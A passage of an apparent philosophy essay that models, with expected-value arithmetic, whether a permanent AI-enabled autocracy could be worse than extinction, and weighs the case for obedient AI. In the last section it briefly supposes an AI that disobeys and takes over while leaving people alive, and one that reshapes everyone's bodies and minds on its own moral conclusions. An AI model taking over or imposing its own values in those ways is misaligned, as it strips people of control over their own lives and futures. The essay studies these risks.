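When v is 0.01 and b is 1 percent, autocracy is worse than extinction even if the horrific future is only about as bad as an excellent future would be good. If v is zero, any chance of a horrific future makes autocracy worse. If v is negative, autocracy is worse even without that chance.

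v could be small in several ways. A ruler might keep only a few favorites, as cousin_it fears, or he might treat different people very differently. The reader who ranked the five futures thought powerful people would have urges both to lord it over others and to be charitable, so some of the powerless would live in "nice charity zones" and others under somebody worse. If 99 percent of people had lives worth +1 and the other 1 percent had lives worth −99, the average would be zero. In this average, certain torture for one person in a hundred counts the same as a 1 percent chance of torture for everyone.

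A more hopeful argument in the post is that states already keep alive many people they don't need, such as prisoners and people on welfare. This is some evidence that the powerful don't discard everybody who is useless to them. But most of the states that treat such people well are democracies, where many voters have been on welfare or have a relative on it.

### What psychology can and can't settle

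Psychology can help estimate b, which could be smaller than the share of controllers who are sadists, because many sadists might not want to torture anyone, and one who did might lose interest or change his mind. But a vengeful ruler could also produce a horrific future, and so could a callous one who ran his economy on AI systems that suffered. These possibilities make b larger, so research on callousness is relevant even if power never makes anyone sadistic.

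Psychology also provides some evidence about v. Experiments in which leaders divide money are weak evidence about how much a ruler would share, because sharing would cost him almost nothing, whereas it cost the leaders more.

No experiment can show how many happy hours make up for an hour of torture, or whether extinction should count as having zero value. Those are ethical judgments, so two people could agree about every study of power and still disagree about whether such an autocracy would be worse than extinction.

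### Ethical views on suffering and extinction

Some philosophers hold suffering-focused views, which give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. In a mild version, each unit of suffering might count ten times as much as a unit of happiness, which multiplies K by ten. In the strongest version, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so any b above zero makes autocracy worse than extinction.

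The strongest version of this view implies that almost any future is worse than extinction, because democracies also contain some extreme suffering and always will. This is a broader conclusion than the forum reply needed. Someone who holds this view may still think autocracy is worse than democracy, but who rules has little effect on whether they judge a future worse than extinction. They could also oppose killing anyone, for instance because they believe people have a right to go on living.

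Another common view is that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. This view also makes autocracy look worse relative to extinction, because future people who enjoyed life under a decent ruler would add nothing to v, while future victims of a sadist would count fully toward K.

Other philosophers think the main loss in extinction is the future that would never happen. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) quotes Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the bigger difference was between the two wars, though most people think it is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Survivors of that war could rebuild, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If humanity's possible history were a day long, everything so far would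 fit into a fraction of a second.

People who agree with Parfit will usually put v high and want very strong reasons before they prefer extinction. But v depends on what the ruler does with the future. The Global Priorities Project counts the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, and a permanent autocracy could fit that description. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 and a dull, stagnant autocracy is worth 10. Extinction would lose 1,000 and the autocracy would lose 990. The autocracy would be nearly as great a disaster as extinction, though still slightly better. It would become worse only if K were large enough, which at b = 1 percent means more than 990.

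Extinction may also deserve a value below zero. If AI killed everyone, about eight billion people who wanted to live would die, many perhaps in terror. If E is the badness of this, autocracy is worse than extinction when bK > (1 − b)v + E. At b = 1 percent, K has to be more than 99v + 100E, so even a modest E makes the required K much larger.

The Global Priorities Project wrote that a long future under "a particularly brutal global totalitarian state could arguably be worse than complete extinction", but did not estimate how likely that was. It also warned against too much confidence in Parfit's argument, because people can reasonably disagree about ethics. 80,000 Hours says that billions of people stuck in a terrible situation, with very little hope of recovery, would be as bad as extinction or even worse. Both were writing about brutal regimes in general, and neither distinguished harsh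 rulers from rulers who want people to suffer.

### Harsh rule and sadistic rule

Surveys suggest this difference matters. For the World Happiness Report, pollsters ask people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In the 2024 edition, Saudi Arabia averaged about 6.6 and China about 6.0, although neither country lets its people choose their rulers. India, a democracy, averaged about 4.1. Afghanistan, under the Taliban, was last at about 1.7.

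Wealth probably explains much of the gap between Saudi Arabia and India, and decades of war explain part of Afghanistan's score. But given the Saudi and Chinese figures, it is hard to argue that losing political freedom alone would make most people's lives worse than nothing. A ruler who banned elections and jailed his critics could still leave v well above zero.

This evidence has problems. People under a dictatorship may be afraid to tell a stranger that their lives are going badly. Pollsters don't visit prison camps, and they can't survey North Korea at all. An average can also hide the suffering of a minority, so a country could score 6 while its government tortured one person in a thousand. The scale also doesn't mark the point below which a life is worse than no life. That point can't be as high as 5, because then the average life in India would be worse than no life, and few Indians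 would agree.

The worst regimes are missing from the data too. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, and nobody was surveying Cambodians about their lives at the time. Today's dictators still need workers and soldiers, so we can't learn from the surveys how people would fare under a ruler who needed nobody. The surveys do suggest that the case for preferring extinction has to rest mainly on rulers who would deliberately torture people or neglect them completely, rather than on ordinary repressive ones.

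### Could keeping sadists out of power backfire?

In a 2024 essay that he warns may no longer reflect his views, Buhler raises two difficulties with trying to lower b by keeping sadists away from powerful AI.

Campaigns against sadistic rulers, and even research on them, might spread the ideas that inspire such people. Buhler suggests checking whether other dark traits became more common after they became well known. Publicity could instead help if it persuaded people with sadistic tendencies to resist those tendencies.

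The other difficulty is that sadism may come with traits that make someone less able to control the long-term future. For example, an impulsive sadist might quarrel with his allies and wreck his own regime within a decade. If we kept him out, a calmer and more capable person might take his place, hold power for millions of years and spread across space. More powerful groups lasting longer would have more chances for conflict, which could cause astronomical suffering even if no one involved was a sadist.

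Buhler also distinguishes sadism from spite, which is wanting to frustrate what other people want, whether or not it hurts them. Some spite may be useful, because people are less likely to bully someone who will retaliate even when doing so hurts him. Removing every nasty trait from leaders, or from AI, might therefore make them easy to bully.

I don't think these worries weigh much against the obvious benefit. Almost any attempt to improve the distant future could have unforeseen effects, so this isn't a special reason to tolerate sadists. The link between sadism and incompetence is more specific, but Buhler offers no evidence that it is strong, and Stalin held on to power for decades. The publicity problem is a better reason to discuss the subject carefully than to ignore it.

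### Extinction is rarely the only alternative

A government deciding whether one official or several should control its AI is changing the chances of many outcomes, not choosing between autocracy and extinction. The same is true even of a company deciding how obedient to make its AI.

If an AI fails to obey, it might take over but leave people alive. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson expected that an AI with some training in kindness might waste much of the future but still create a lot of value by human standards.

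Value-aligned AI could also go wrong without killing anyone. *Terrified Comments* describes a hypothetical AI that has learned never to write erotica, concludes that human sexuality is immoral, and alters everyone's body and mind to remove it. Most people would hate that, but it is neither extinction nor torture.

Someone could believe that autocracy is worse than extinction and still want obedient AI, if obedience also made better futures more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI more obedient would cut the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points. Autocracy would gain 4 of those points, and a future in which people shared power, which we can value at 1, would gain the other 6. Suppose also that v is zero and b is 10 percent, so that autocracy on its own is worse than extinction. The change is then worth 0.06 − 0.004K, which is positive as long as K is less than 15. If all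 10 points went to autocracy, someone with these beliefs should oppose the change.

This assumes that a future of shared power would be excellent, but it might not be. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* lists reasons to expect a dystopia even without a dictator. One is that companies and political groups are getting better at persuasion and at creating addictions, so people increasingly do things that don't serve what they really value. If the shared future were worth 0.2 instead of 1, obedient AI would be an improvement only if K were less than 3.
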